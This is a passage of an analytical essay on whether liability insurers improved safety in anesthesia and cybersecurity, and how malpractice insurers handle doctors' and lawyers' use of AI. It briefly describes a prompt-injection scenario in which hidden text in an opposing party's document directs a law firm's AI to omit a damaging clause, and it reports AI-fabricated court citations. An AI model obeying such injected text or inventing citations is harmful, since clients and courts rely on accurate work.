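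The comparison is weak. By then some departments required the course for hospital credentials and the others effectively required it, so anyone who still had not taken it was unusual in some way, perhaps careless or about to retire. A successful discount leaves few ordinary policyholders without the precaution, so an insurer that wanted to know whether the precaution worked would have to find out early.

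If people who take the course have fewer claims, the insurer can profitably charge them less even if the course teaches them nothing. CRICO gave obstetricians, whose claims cost it much more, a 10% incentive for simulation or teamwork training before there was enough experience to judge the training.

### Did the monitors save lives?

The most direct evidence in favor comes from anesthesiologists who reread old claims and asked whether better monitoring would have prevented the injury. Ward reported that in 156 of the early files, they judged that oximetry and capnography would have prevented 20% of the complications. Those preventable complications accounted for $13 million of the $24 million paid. *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (Tinker, Dull and colleagues, 1989) covered a larger set of 1,097 claims. Reviewers judged 31.5% of the injuries preventable with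 additional monitors, and thought the two devices together could have prevented 93% of these. The preventable injuries cost 11 times as much as the others.

However, the reviewers knew how each case had ended. Caplan reports in *Closed Claims Project Subject of ASA Panel* that preliminary research by the project showed physicians' judgments of a case were "strongly biased by outcome". Knowing that a patient died for lack of oxygen makes it easy to believe that an alarm would have saved her, even though someone in the operating room would still have had to hear it, believe it and find the cause.

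Claims also fell. Turpin reports that the Massachusetts JUA averaged six to eight claims a year for hypoxic injury (injury from lack of oxygen) between 1975 and the start of its program in July 1987. Six more came in by the end of 1987, none against an anesthesiologist in the program. There were then no claims until April 1989, and only two in the following eleven months, one of which the investigators traced to an equipment problem. If claims had continued at seven a year, the chance of fifteen months without one would have been less than one in a thousand.

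Something changed, but it is hard to say what. Pierce, in *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining*, counts 27 major hypoxic claims at the JUA in the 18 months before the end of 1986, far more than Turpin's average suggests. Either Pierce and Turpin counted different things, or the program began just after an unusually bad period, in which case some improvement was likely even without the program.

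The delay between injuries and claims creates another difficulty. If the JUA counted claims by the date it received them, some of the 1988 claims should have come from accidents before the program began, which new monitors could not have prevented. If it counted them by the date of the accident, it was too soon to be sure that all the claims had arrived. This matters less for anesthesia than for a missed tumor, since a patient's failure to wake up is obvious at once. Still, in APSF's *Result of Standards Cited as Unclear So Far*, a Massachusetts contributor warned that nobody had yet studied the years just before the program and that "no valid before-and-after comparison can be made".

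Eichhorn compared accidents before and after the standards at Harvard, where he could count patients as well as claims. Islam and Auerbach report in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* that among about a million patients between 1976 and 1988, he found 11 major accidents due solely to anesthesia, only one of them after the standards took effect in mid-1985.

At the earlier rate of ten accidents in nine and a half years, Harvard could have expected between three and four in the remaining three and a half years. It would have had one or none about 12% of the time by luck alone. Islam and Auerbach note that the difference was not statistically significant. Eichhorn had also led the work on the standards he was evaluating.

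### The case against

Anesthesiologists' claims were improving before the ASA adopted its monitoring standards. *Anesthesia Claims Decrease* (Wood, 1986) reports figures from St. Paul Fire and Marine, a large national malpractice insurer. In 1979, its anesthesiologists had 39% more claims than its average physician. By 1985 they had only 4.7% more, and the company cut their relativity from 5 to 4 that July, over a year before the standards were adopted. Wood notes that anesthesia claims were still severe, and the monitors were meant to reduce that severity.

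Sabella's *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums* reports that The Doctors Company in California charged anesthesiologists 58% more than it charged its average physician in 1976 and 17% less in 1987. Most of the claims behind the 1987 price must also have predated the standards, because the company was only then writing them into its policies.

The most awkward evidence comes from the Closed Claims Project. In *Trends in Anesthesia-related Death and Brain Damage*, Cheney and colleagues (2006) found that the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage had fallen steadily since 1975, and that the fall appeared unrelated to the use of the two monitors. Reviewers in an earlier study for the same project had judged almost a third of injuries preventable, but they were imagining what a monitor would have done, while the 2006 study could draw on claims from years when most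 operating rooms had monitors.

Moller and colleagues (1993) randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients in Denmark to be monitored with or without a pulse oximeter. Staff diagnosed low blood oxygen 19 times as often in the patients with oximeters, and fewer of those patients showed signs of too little blood reaching the heart muscle. But 10% of the patients with oximeters had a complication after surgery, compared with 9.4% of those without, and equal numbers died in hospital. Most of the Danish anesthesiologists said they felt safer with an oximeter. Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014) reviewed this trial and four smaller ones in *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* and found no evidence that oximetry changes patients' outcomes.

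The trial was far too small to show whether oximeters prevent the accidents that had worried Harvard's insurer. Before the standards, Harvard had about one major accident per 73,000 patients. At that rate, the roughly 10,400 Danish patients without oximeters would be expected to have about 0.14 such accidents, so the trial would almost certainly have missed the benefit even if oximeters prevented every one. The trial is strong evidence against the idea that oximetry greatly reduces ordinary complications. Islam and Auerbach conclude that any benefit may be too small for a feasible study to find.

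Even the size of the improvement is in doubt. Hyman and Silver cite estimates that the death rate from anesthesia fell from one in 10,000 or 20,000 to one in 200,000. They also cite a study in which Lagasse found a stable rate of about one in 13,000. A defender of the profession replied that anesthesiologists now accept much frailer patients.

Eichhorn's own premiums fell by 66% between 1986 and 1991. He takes this as a form of proof that the standards worked, because "insurance company actuaries are inherently not charitable." The drop is good evidence that the insurer expected to pay less for anesthesia claims, but it does not show whether the cause was monitors, better training, safer drugs or the general cut in premiums that Harvard's physicians received in 1989.

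*ASA Panel Examines Improved Anesthesia Mortality/Morbidity* (Eichhorn, 1990) describes a 1989 meeting at which nine speakers each argued for a different cause of lower anesthesia mortality and morbidity. The speaker from Nellcor, an oximeter manufacturer, credited monitors. Cheney credited standards, but thought that the publicity around them had done more than the standards themselves. Cooper credited researchers, and gave lawyers indirect credit for causing the financial crisis that made everyone act.

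Monitoring probably prevented some catastrophes. Posner found that claims from failures of breathing fell from 36% of the total in the 1970s to 14% in the 1990s, with undetected esophageal intubation almost disappearing. Cheney found that claims from difficult intubation, which a monitor does little to prevent, stayed about level as a share of severe injuries. This is the pattern one would expect if the monitors worked, but it doesn't show how many people they saved.

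### Files without a denominator

Calculating the risk of anesthesia requires the number of injuries and the number of anesthetics given. Claims files contain only cases in which somebody complained. The insurers in the Closed Claims Project covered about 14,500 of the country's 23,000 anesthesiologists, but nobody knew how many patients those physicians had anesthetized.

The project therefore reports shares of claims, which can mislead because the share of severe injuries can fall even when their number doesn't. Cheney found that death and brain damage made up 56% of claims in the 1970s and 31% in the 1990s. Suppose an insurer starts with 100 claims, 56 of them severe. If severe claims stay at 56 while minor ones rise from 44 to 125, the severe share drops to 31%, even though just as many patients have died or suffered brain damage. Cheney acknowledges that the claims data can't rule this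 out, and relies instead on lower premiums as a sign that severe injuries did decline.

Judging a device also requires knowing what share of all patients it was used on, which the claims don't show. If a monitor was in use in 70% of the claims from some year, that is a good sign if 95% of all patients had one, but a bad sign if only half did.

The project's researchers knew this, so for children they created a registry. From 1994 it collected reports of cardiac arrests during anesthesia from 63 institutions, along with the number of anesthetics they gave. It recorded nearly 300 arrests in over a million anesthetics, which allowed Cheney to report a rate of 2.7 per 10,000. An AI system's operator could record every use automatically, so insurers that pool reports of AI failures should also collect the number of uses.

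### The wider case for insurers

*How Liability Insurers Protect Patients and Improve Safety* (Baker and Silver, 2019) treats anesthesia as part of a broader pattern and lists six things that malpractice insurers do for patients. Insurers identify poor providers so that other institutions can act. They set premiums according to risk and refuse the worst applicants. They collect data on the causes of injuries, inspect medical facilities and teach providers to manage their risks. They also give money and staff to patient safety organizations.

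CRICO did several of these activities at Harvard, and the JUA's discount is a clear example of basing premiums on risk. But a list of activities shows only that insurers made an effort, and Baker and Silver acknowledge that a survey like theirs cannot determine whether liability insurance makes providers more or less careful.

Hyman and Silver make the stronger argument that anesthesiologists improved because patients sued them. Pierce had known for years that many deaths were preventable, and the profession had done little. It acted after two insurance crises and a 1982 ABC television program warning that 6,000 people would die or suffer brain damage. Pierce named malpractice claims and bad publicity as the main reasons. On this account, high premiums drove the change, and the discounts came after it had begun.

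High premiums alone do not explain anesthesia's success, because obstetrics and neurosurgery faced them too and did not match it. Hyman and Silver describe anesthesia as the only area of medicine that approaches industrial standards of quality. They argue that most providers still feel too little pressure because so few injured patients sue. That may be true, but anesthesiologists also had advantages that high premiums could not have given other specialties.

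### What made anesthesia an easy case

A few problems caused most of the disasters. Cheney names inadequate ventilation, esophageal intubation and difficult intubation as the most common, and oximeters and capnographs could warn of the first two. But nobody knew how to prevent nerve damage, which many patients suffered even though staff had positioned and padded them properly. Insurers therefore had no precaution against it to reward, and claims for nerve damage did not fall.

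The anesthesiologists also belonged to one specialty with one national society, which owned the standard. Pierce often remarked that physicians resent being told what to do. They would surely have resented it more from an insurance company. At Harvard, Holzer needed to persuade only a few department chiefs, who then wrote rules for their own staff.

Oximeters were expensive enough in 1986 to make the ASA hesitate, but the low cost per patient eventually helped adoption. One device could serve every patient who passed through an operating room, and Islam and Auerbach describe the added cost per patient as minimal.

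AI in professional work has few of these advantages. A system that drafts contracts and a system that reads scans fail in different ways, and the lawyers and radiologists who use them have no professional society in common. An insurer would have to look for the recurring failure in each use and find a precaution against it. Anesthesiologists were lucky that blood oxygen is easy to measure and that a low reading means trouble whatever the cause. No similar measurement exists for a wrong diagnosis, so a physician or another AI system has to check the answer and may make the same mistake.

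## Cyber insurance and the underwriting of computer systems

Cyber insurance pays a company's costs when criminals steal its data or disable its computers. Depending on the policy, those costs can include the investigation, lost business, a ransom and the lawsuits that follow, so cyber insurance is only partly liability insurance. But it is the closest insurers have come to underwriting AI on a large scale, because they have to judge complicated software that changes during the policy. Unlike an oximeter, which could warn an anesthesiologist in 2000 just as it could in 1990, a defense against hackers may work only until they find a way around it.

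### From data breaches to ransomware

The cyber insurance market grew out of a 2002 California law, the first in any state to require companies to report breaches of residents' personal information. People sued when they learned that thieves had their data, and companies looked for insurance against the lawsuits. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 Ponemon Institute study in which the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detection and investigation, and $170,000 on notifying people.

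By 2012 the US government hoped that insurers would do much of a regulator's work. That October the Department of Homeland Security brought experts to Washington to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Fire insurers had already given building owners a reason to install sprinklers. In theory, cyber insurers could learn from their claims which defenses worked, offer discounts for them and update their requirements at every renewal, while a government agency might take years to change one rule.

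However, insurers' best records were of stolen personal data, because the law made companies report those breaches. The records were little help with ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a company's files and demand payment to unlock them. Ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, which insurers had not expected. They doubled or tripled many policyholders' premiums, according to Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). The market survived, and NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) puts worldwide premiums at nearly $15 billion in 2024.

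### Questionnaires, required controls and scans

For most of this history, an underwriter learned about a company's security by sending it a long questionnaire. The company had to say, for example, whether it encrypted its data, installed software updates promptly, and used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone.

A truthful answer on an application form can still mislead the insurer. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of a company that uses multi-factor authentication but forgets to switch it on for some old accounts. Other answers are wrong because the person filling in the form misunderstood the question or lied. The insurer also can't learn from the form about security gaps that appear after it is completed.

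Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that after the ransomware losses, insurers reached a consensus on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, software that watches each computer for signs of an intruder. Insurers had more power to insist on such controls when cover was expensive and hard to find. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, think that if reinsurers and oversight bodies had pressed for minimum controls sooner, multi-factor authentication would have spread earlier and limited the surge in ransomware. They are defending insurance as a regulator, but they concede that insurers acted late.

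Insurers also began to check companies' systems themselves. An "outside-in" scan takes minutes and examines the systems that a company exposes to the internet. It shows roughly what an outside attacker would see, but not whether the company could restore its files from a backup. Some insurers now get information about security settings from the cloud companies that host their policyholders' systems. Insurers still assess large clients with complex risks more thoroughly, by hand.

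Some insurers keep scanning a policyholder's systems after issuing the policy and alert the policyholder when they find a weakness. Unlike the other methods described here, continuous scanning can prevent a loss during the policy year. A questionnaire mostly helps the insurer decide whom to cover and what to charge.

### The case that insurers did little for security

Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law, and Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy, think the hopes of 2012 were not met. In their view, cyber insurers help companies pay for incidents and avoid liability for them but do little to make the companies' computers harder to attack.

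Insurers lacked data on cyber incidents because companies had no duty to report most incidents other than breaches of personal information, and feared lawsuits and bad publicity if they did. Insurers gradually built up their own claims files, but attackers changed tactics as companies changed defenses, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. The president did not sign a federal act requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents until 2022, twenty years after California passed its breach notification law.

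Insurers also lack good evidence about which controls work best, because they often have no record of which controls a company had running when it was attacked.

Insurers could learn more by inspecting computer systems, but brokers and clients dislike intrusive assessments and can go to a competitor with a shorter application form. Schwarcz and Wolff say most insurers therefore set premiums mainly by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spends heavily on security pays about as much as a careless rival of the same size.

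Trout and colleagues also warn that underwriters lose leverage over policyholders in a soft market, when insurers cut prices to win business. The current market is soft. According to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026), the rating agency AM Best found that US prices fell in the first quarter of 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row. The loss ratio for 2025 was 53%, the first above 50% since the ransomware spike. The next few years would be a good test of whether insurers hold firm on security requirements when customers can easily leave.

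### Lawyers and the missing incident reports

When hackers break into an insured company, the insurer often supplies a lawyer to run the response, and the lawyer brings in the technical investigators. This arrangement helps keep the investigators' findings from anyone who later sues. A clear written account of what went wrong could be the best evidence against the company, for instance if it showed that the company had ignored a known security flaw for six months.

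Schwarcz and Wolff report that some of these lawyers do not want anyone to record or share which safeguards were in place. Trout, who disagrees with them about much else, adds that lawyers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked. The company may then repair the damage without learning how the attackers got in, so the insurer has reduced the expected cost of a lawsuit but made another breach more likely.

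In anesthesiology, insurers let physicians read thousands of files, but only after the claims had closed and the danger of a lawsuit was mostly past. Twenty-nine unrecognized esophageal intubations were informative in 1986 because somebody had written down what happened to each patient. Cyber insurers would find this approach harder to copy, because attackers may have moved on to other methods by the time a lawsuit ends, and the file may contain nothing useful if the lawyer discouraged a written report.

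In 2021 several large insurers formed CyberAcuView, which analyzes its members' combined data. Trout and colleagues want insurers to go further with AI and require a structured report on the causes of a major claim before settling it. They argue that an AI system's rate of made-up answers is less sensitive than a breach report, since it neither helps attackers nor reveals personal information. That may be true of the rate itself, but a hospital facing a lawsuit over a missed cancer would be much less willing to share a report showing that its staff had known the rate and kept using the system.

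### How far the argument reaches AI

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the pattern and base premiums on a company's size and industry, because few companies report AI failures and most insurers lack the expertise to examine an AI system. They add that each insurer may have less chance to build up expertise in AI than in cyber risk, because AI losses may fall under many kinds of insurance, while separate policies now cover most cyber risk.

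This last point seems weaker for professional services. A malpractice insurer may know little about neural networks, but it knows what a missed tumor costs and how juries react to one. Trout and colleagues suggest estimating the cost of an AI error from similar human errors, and a specialist insurer is well placed to do this.

The two scholars' doubts are strongest about general-purpose systems and catastrophes. They think insurers might build reliable models of self-driving car crashes, which are frequent enough to count and hard to hide. They also acknowledge that a few insurers have for years sold guarantees of AI systems' performance on narrow tasks, and that historical data may be useful where companies have used AI for some time in a narrowly defined area. They want governments to require reporting, audits and tests, but admit that regulators will struggle with many of the same problems.

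In his reply, Trout accepts that insurers need help from the law, especially disclosure rules. But he thinks continuous scanning has started to solve the information problem, and that the agreement on multi-factor authentication proves some precautions keep working even against clever opponents. He also defends crude pricing, arguing that premiums that rise with the amount of AI a company sells or uses will discourage excessive risk even when the insurer cannot tell a careful company from a careless one.

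Trout's argument mainly concerns the companies that develop the most advanced AI, and it works less well for a hospital. Suppose an insurer charges two dollars for every scan an AI system reads, whichever system it is. The charge gives the hospital a reason to use AI less, but no reason to choose a more accurate system. Using AI less would harm patients if the system misses fewer tumors than the radiologists do.

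### Discounts of up to 25%

Trout and colleagues also offer evidence that insurers reward and improve security. Some of them work for insurers or for Trout's company, which sells AI insurance, and they admit that scholars are generally skeptical of cyber insurers' ability to reduce harm. The first of the three main figures they cite is the discount that insurers "routinely" give for excellent security, which they say can reach 25%.

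For *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019), Panda, Woods and colleagues downloaded the cyber insurance rate filings in California. They set aside off-the-shelf policies whose price did not vary with revenue, industry or security, and chose a filing that explicitly mentioned discounts for firewalls. A filing like this shows that an insurer's price list includes a discount, but not how many customers received one or whether any of them bought a firewall to get it.

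Panda and colleagues studied when an insurer should check whether a customer deserved the discount. In their model, applicants may exaggerate their security, and the insurer can pay for an audit after an incident. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem.

A company pays $10,000 a year for cover and could get 25% off by installing a control that costs $6,000 a year to run. The $2,500 discount alone does not justify the expense. The company could also get the discount by falsely saying it had installed the control. It has a 2% chance each year of a $200,000 loss, and the insurer pays nothing if it audits the claim and finds the lie. If the insurer audits every claim, lying costs the company an average of $4,000 a year, which is more than the discount saves. If the insurer audits only half of all claims, the expected cost falls to $2,000 and the company saves money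 by lying. The insurer has to audit more than 62.5% of claims to prevent this.

If a company already has the control, the discount rewards it for something it would have done anyway. The insurer may still profit by attracting low-risk customers, as with the Harvard insurer's discount for simulation training.

### Why some insurers have much lower loss ratios

The second figure comes from NAIC data on the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups. Trout and colleagues ranked the groups by loss ratio for each year from 2018 to 2024 and compared the best quartile with the worst. The gap was 53 percentage points in 2019 and 74 in 2020, when ransomware claims were surging. They conclude that the better insurers chose their customers more carefully, required better security and helped policyholders avoid losses.

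Some of this gap comes from the ranking itself. If 20 equally skilled insurers had loss ratios that differed only by luck, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the five luckiest would finish about 49 points ahead of the five unluckiest in an average year. A gap would also appear every year, because some insurers always rank first and others last. The same insurers staying near the top would be much better evidence of skill. Trout and colleagues mention low loss ratios at two specialists, Corvus and Beazley, but the 36% they cite for Corvus comes from a press release.

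A loss ratio also depends on price. If two insurers each pay $6 million in claims, and one collects $10 million in premiums while the other collects $20 million, their loss ratios are 60% and 30%, even though their customers suffered the same losses. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the gap later narrowed as insurers raised premiums, which is a good reason not to treat the gap as a measure of security.

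Insurers also sell different cyber products. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* reports AM Best's average premiums of $2,287 for a primary cyber policy and $151 for cyber cover added to another policy. In 2025 the loss ratio was 55.9% for surplus lines insurers, which mostly take risks that ordinary insurers avoid, and 50.2% for other insurers. A difference between two companies' loss ratios may reflect which of these businesses they are in.

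An AM Best analyst told Reinsurance News that large companies with sophisticated defenses have for several years been moving some or all of their cyber risk into captives, which are insurers they own. NAIC's data exclude those captives. Every insurer's loss ratio could therefore rise because well-defended customers left, even if all the remaining customers had improved their security.

Selecting customers carefully can help prevent attacks if a company that is refused cover fixes its security to get insured. But if the company buys from a competitor or goes without insurance, the first insurer's loss ratio falls and the company is as easy to attack as before. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, that better risk selection could cut cyber insurers' loss ratios by 16%, but an insurer could achieve that entire reduction without preventing any attacks.

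### The German comparison

The third figure appears to compare insured companies with everyone else. Trout and colleagues describe a survey of German businesses in which losses to insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%.

The comparison comes from Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025), which attributes the 70% to "insurance industry figures" rather than a survey of businesses. Allianz's footnote for the 250% leads to an annual survey by Bitkom, the German digital industry association, which asks companies about the damage they have suffered. The 2025 edition, *Wirtschaftsschutz 2025*, surveyed 1,002 companies with at least ten employees and estimated losses for the whole economy from their answers.

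The comparison is between insurers' figures and companies' own survey estimates of their damage. Insurers count what their policies cover, up to a limit and usually after a deductible. Companies may count lost customers, stolen designs and any other loss they attribute to the attack. If criminals turned to stealing trade secrets, the survey total could rise sharply while insured losses barely changed.

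*Mehr Cyberschäden durch verschärfte IT-Bedrohungslage* (2024) quotes the head of the German insurers' association as saying that cyber payouts rose by almost 50% in 2023, to €180 million. Because payouts can change that much in one year, a four-year growth rate also depends heavily on its start and end years.

Even a perfect count would not correct for differences between companies that buy insurance and those that don't. Only about one German company in twenty has cyber cover. Tresa Stephens, who runs Allianz's North American cyber business, says in the same report that buyers "tend to be risk aware" and are more willing to invest in security. Insurers also turn away companies with weak defenses. The insured companies would probably have done better even without insurers' advice, though the advice may have helped.

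A fairer test would compare companies that an insurer had narrowly accepted for cover with those it had narrowly refused. Their security would be similar at the start, so a later difference in attacks would be easier to attribute to the insurance. The researchers would have to count attacks the same way in both groups, so they could not rely on claims.

### Which controls go with fewer claims

Recent claims reports offer limited evidence about particular controls, weaker than that from the Danish trial of oximeters. Allianz found that in more than 80% of its claims above €1 million, the policyholder's own decisions had contributed significantly to the size of the loss. Allianz thinks basic measures such as software updates, backups and multi-factor authentication could have prevented or contained most of these incidents. These judgments were made after the attacks had succeeded, and knowing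 the outcome can easily bias such judgments, as it did among reviewers of anesthesia claims. Assessing the controls would also require knowing how many companies with the same weaknesses had no large claim.

Allianz also says that early detection can make an attack a thousand times cheaper. Its example is a manufacturer with 2,000 employees that loses €20,000 if it catches the intruder at once and €20 million if the intruder encrypts everything. Early detection surely saves money, but the example compares a very good outcome with a very bad one, so it cannot show how often detection software prevents the bad one.

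Risk & Insurance's *Ransom Payments Drop 44% Even as Cyber Claims Surge, Cowbell Reports* (2026) covers a report by the cyber insurer Cowbell, which found that companies were paying less to unlock their files as their backups improved. The link is plausible, because a company that can restore its files has little reason to pay to unlock them. But payments to stop criminals from publishing stolen data were rising, and backups don't protect against that. Allianz saw the same change in its large claims, where the share of losses involving data theft rose from 25% in 2024 to 40% in the first half of 2025. Backups seem to have worked against file locking, and attackers responded by turning to threats to publish stolen data.

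Insurers disagree on whether cyberattacks are becoming less costly for the companies they hit. Allianz reported that the severity of its claims fell by more than half in the first half of 2025, and attributed much of the drop to large companies' spending on security. Chubb, another large insurer, found that severity had nearly doubled for large businesses in its claims through December 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026). Chubb's explanations included costlier business interruptions and privacy lawsuits. The two insurers cover different companies and may measure severity differently, but if better security had made attacks on large companies much less costly in general, Chubb should have seen this in its own claims.

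Cyber insurers are better placed than the Closed Claims Project was to measure what works, because they know how many policyholders they have as well as how many made a claim. But they don't reliably know which policyholders had a given security control. Suppose 1,000 policyholders say they use multi-factor authentication everywhere, but only 600 do. The 600 each have a 1% chance of a claim, and the other 400 each have a 4% chance, the same as companies that admit they don't use it. The 1,000 will make 22 claims on average, a rate of 2.2%, so multi-factor authentication will seem to prevent 45% of claims when it really prevents 75%.

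Bad questionnaires can therefore make a good control look mediocre. This is a reason to doubt the strongest version of Schwarcz and Wolff's argument, since the evidence that controls work would also be weak if they worked but insurers recorded them badly. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard, but gives no data. Insurers probably sped up its adoption, but companies also had their own reasons to adopt it, since insurance covers only 28% of an insured company's losses in the average breach, according to Trout and colleagues.

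### Attackers and ordinary mistakes

Most large cyber losses still come from deliberate attacks. Attacks made up about 60% of the value of Allianz's large cyber claims in the first half of 2025, down from over 80% in 2021. The rest came from legal claims against technology and media companies and from disruption at policyholders' suppliers, though some of that disruption may also have begun with an attack. In 2024, technical failures, including the CrowdStrike outage, accounted for about 10%.

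Attackers look for flaws that the last test missed, and AI is speeding up the search. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Trout and colleagues note that Mozilla used it to help fix 423 security bugs in Firefox that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025. An insurer that scanned a company in March would have had little idea what an attacker with such a model could do to it in May.

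In ordinary use, a system that reads chest scans has no opponent trying to get past it. If it misses 60 tumors in a test on 2,000 scans that each contain one, its true miss rate on similar scans is probably between 2.3% and 3.8%, and that will still be true next month if the system and the patients stay the same. Trout and colleagues call such a test a performance evaluation and propose that insurers use the results in place of the claims history they lack. When the developer releases a new version, the insurer can repeat the test in days instead of waiting years for claims.

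Schwarcz and Wolff recognize that accidental errors could be easier to predict than attacks, but they think AI is changing too fast for past losses to help much outside narrow, established uses. This objection applies less to testing the current version of a system. Much professional work also consists of narrow tasks that people have done for decades, so there are plenty of old cases to test on. A general-purpose agent that drafts a contract one day and gives tax advice the next is harder to test, because nobody can list all its tasks in advance.

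Professional AI systems will face some attackers too. In a lawsuit, a document from the other side could contain hidden text that instructs a law firm's AI system to leave out a damaging clause, which is called prompt injection. Testers can try such attacks, but an attacker can try one they did not think of. An insurer could use test results to price the ordinary mistakes of an AI scan reader, but might still have to treat the law firm's risk of prompt injection much as it treats hacking, with required safeguards, frequent retesting and a limit on what it will pay.

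## What existing policies say when doctors, lawyers and firms use AI

Most doctors and lawyers who use AI at work seem to have malpractice policies that don't mention it. Their insurers publish plenty of advice on using the tools safely, and lawyers' insurers have started asking about AI at renewal, but the policies reflect little of this. By contrast, many insurers of ordinary business risks have already filed clauses that exclude losses from AI.

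### Advice to physicians

Much of the advice concerns AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note for the physician to check and sign. Physicians Practice (2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which four in five physicians used AI professionally, about twice the share in 2023. It attributes much of the rise to documentation tools.

ProAssurance's *AI in Healthcare* (2025) recommends that each patient sign a form explaining how the AI scribe works, what data it keeps and when it deletes them. The physician should also ask for consent aloud at every visit and record the answer, partly because some states require everyone's consent to a recording. TMLT warns in *Using AI medical scribes* that physicians who get used to a scribe may sign its notes without reading them carefully. MICA, another malpractice insurer, raises concerns about privacy and data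 security.

None of this appears to bind the physician. The Doctors Company's *AI Scribe Risk Mitigation Checklist for Practices and Clinicians* (2026) comes with a notice that its guidelines "are not rules". Deepika Srivastava, the company's chief operating officer, says in Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025) that the company has no exclusion for AI and would defend a physician if AI played a role in a claim. So a physician who ignores the checklist probably keeps her cover, though she is more likely to lose a lawsuit.

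Srivastava also says that some other insurers are adding riders, which are policy amendments that do bind the physician. These may distinguish between tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and experimental ones. This is the closest malpractice insurance comes to a list of approved tools, and the insurers would be relying on the FDA's judgment instead of their own.

ProAssurance sees "scant justification" for keeping an AI scribe's audio once the note is in the medical record. If a patient sues, her lawyer can demand the recording, and even a small discrepancy between it and the note could make the whole record look unreliable. The advice is sensible for defending claims, but following it destroys evidence that ProAssurance would need to judge the scribe, because comparing recordings with notes is the obvious way to measure how often a scribe makes mistakes. Lawyers did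 much the same in cyber insurance when they discouraged written incident reports. A practice could check a random sample of notes against the audio before deleting it, though a patient's lawyer might then demand the results.

### Questions for law firms

Lawyers' insurers ask more about AI. In England, one firm owner told the Law Society Gazette that this year's renewal form had an unbelievable number of questions about AI, covering the firm's policies, its risk plans and what staff were doing. Marc Rowson of the broker Lockton told a Law Society conference that insurers care about accuracy, data security and precautions, but the market is still in its "fact-finding stage". Insurers mostly want to know whether a firm has a risk policy, and they don't look closely at what is in it.

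American insurers are at a similar stage. In IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, Jencap broker Sean Burke calls the renewal question "largely a check-the-box inquiry" and says the vast majority of law firms' policies have no express AI exclusion.

A firm may tick a box to confirm that it has an AI policy even if nobody follows the policy. Cyber insurers' questions about multi-factor authentication have the same weakness. In one poll at the Law Society's conference, 14% of delegates agreed that AI was "allowed but largely unmanaged". Eloise Butterworth, a compliance consultant, thinks insurers will worry more about firms that say they have banned AI, since their staff probably use it anyway without controls.

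A firm's answers on an insurance application can bind it even if the policy has no AI clause. According to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*, an incomplete or inaccurate answer about AI could lead the insurer to deny a claim or rescind the policy. An American firm that writes "a lawyer checks all AI output" has therefore come close to accepting that check as a condition of cover. English solicitors are safer because their regulator's rules stop insurers from refusing a claim over a false answer.

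Insurers also advise lawyers. The Professional Liability Fund, which provides Oregon lawyers with their basic malpractice cover, recommends in its *Generative AI Policy Development Guidelines for Law Firms* (2026) that a person review whatever the AI produces and that firms forbid using general-purpose AI tools to generate citations. CNA's *Building a Safe and Practical Law Firm Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) repeats the California bar's warning against putting client confidences into tools without adequate safeguards. Burke recommends getting the client's approval and keeping an audit trail of AI-generated content, which is nearly the opposite of ProAssurance's advice on audio.

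No insurer seems to offer professionals a discount for any of this. Texas anesthesiologists could eventually save 25% by monitoring their patients to the profession's standard, but there is no sign yet of an equivalent discount for a physician who reads her AI scribe's notes. Burke, a broker, predicts that firms without documented AI protocols will drop out of insurers' "preferred-risk tiers" within 12 to 18 months and miss the best terms, but he does not put a figure on the difference.

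### Citations to cases that do not exist

The best-known AI mistake in law is the fabricated citation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case in New York, lawyers for an airline passenger cited several court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Many similar cases have followed. IA Magazine reports that a California court fined an attorney $10,000 in September 2025 for an appeal containing 21 fake quotations. An English judge called the use of fake citations "appalling professional misbehaviour".

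These cases probably cost insurers less than their publicity suggests. Malpractice policies generally don't cover court fines. To win damages from a lawyer, a client must show that the mistake caused a loss. In *Mata*, the judge dismissed the passenger's suit because the passenger had filed it too late, so genuine citations probably would not have saved it. A missing clause in a large contract would get less publicity but could cost an insurer far more.

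Even when a client loses money, the insurer might resist paying. If a firm files a brief with six fictitious cases that it has not checked properly, Burke thinks an insurer would call this "outside the construct of a legal service" and therefore not covered by a policy for legal services. The Utah State Bar's *Insurance Coverage Issues for Lawyers in the Era of Generative AI* takes the same view of a lawyer who decides to trust AI output blindly, and adds that the decision might trigger the policy's exclusion for intentional acts.

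This argument seems too broad, because it would also deny cover to a lawyer who copies a citation from an old brief without looking it up. Malpractice insurance exists to cover that kind of carelessness. The lawyer in Burke's example intended to file a brief, not to mislead the court. But if judges accepted the argument, human review would become a condition of cover in every law firm's policy, even if no insurer wrote it in.

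### Counting the claims

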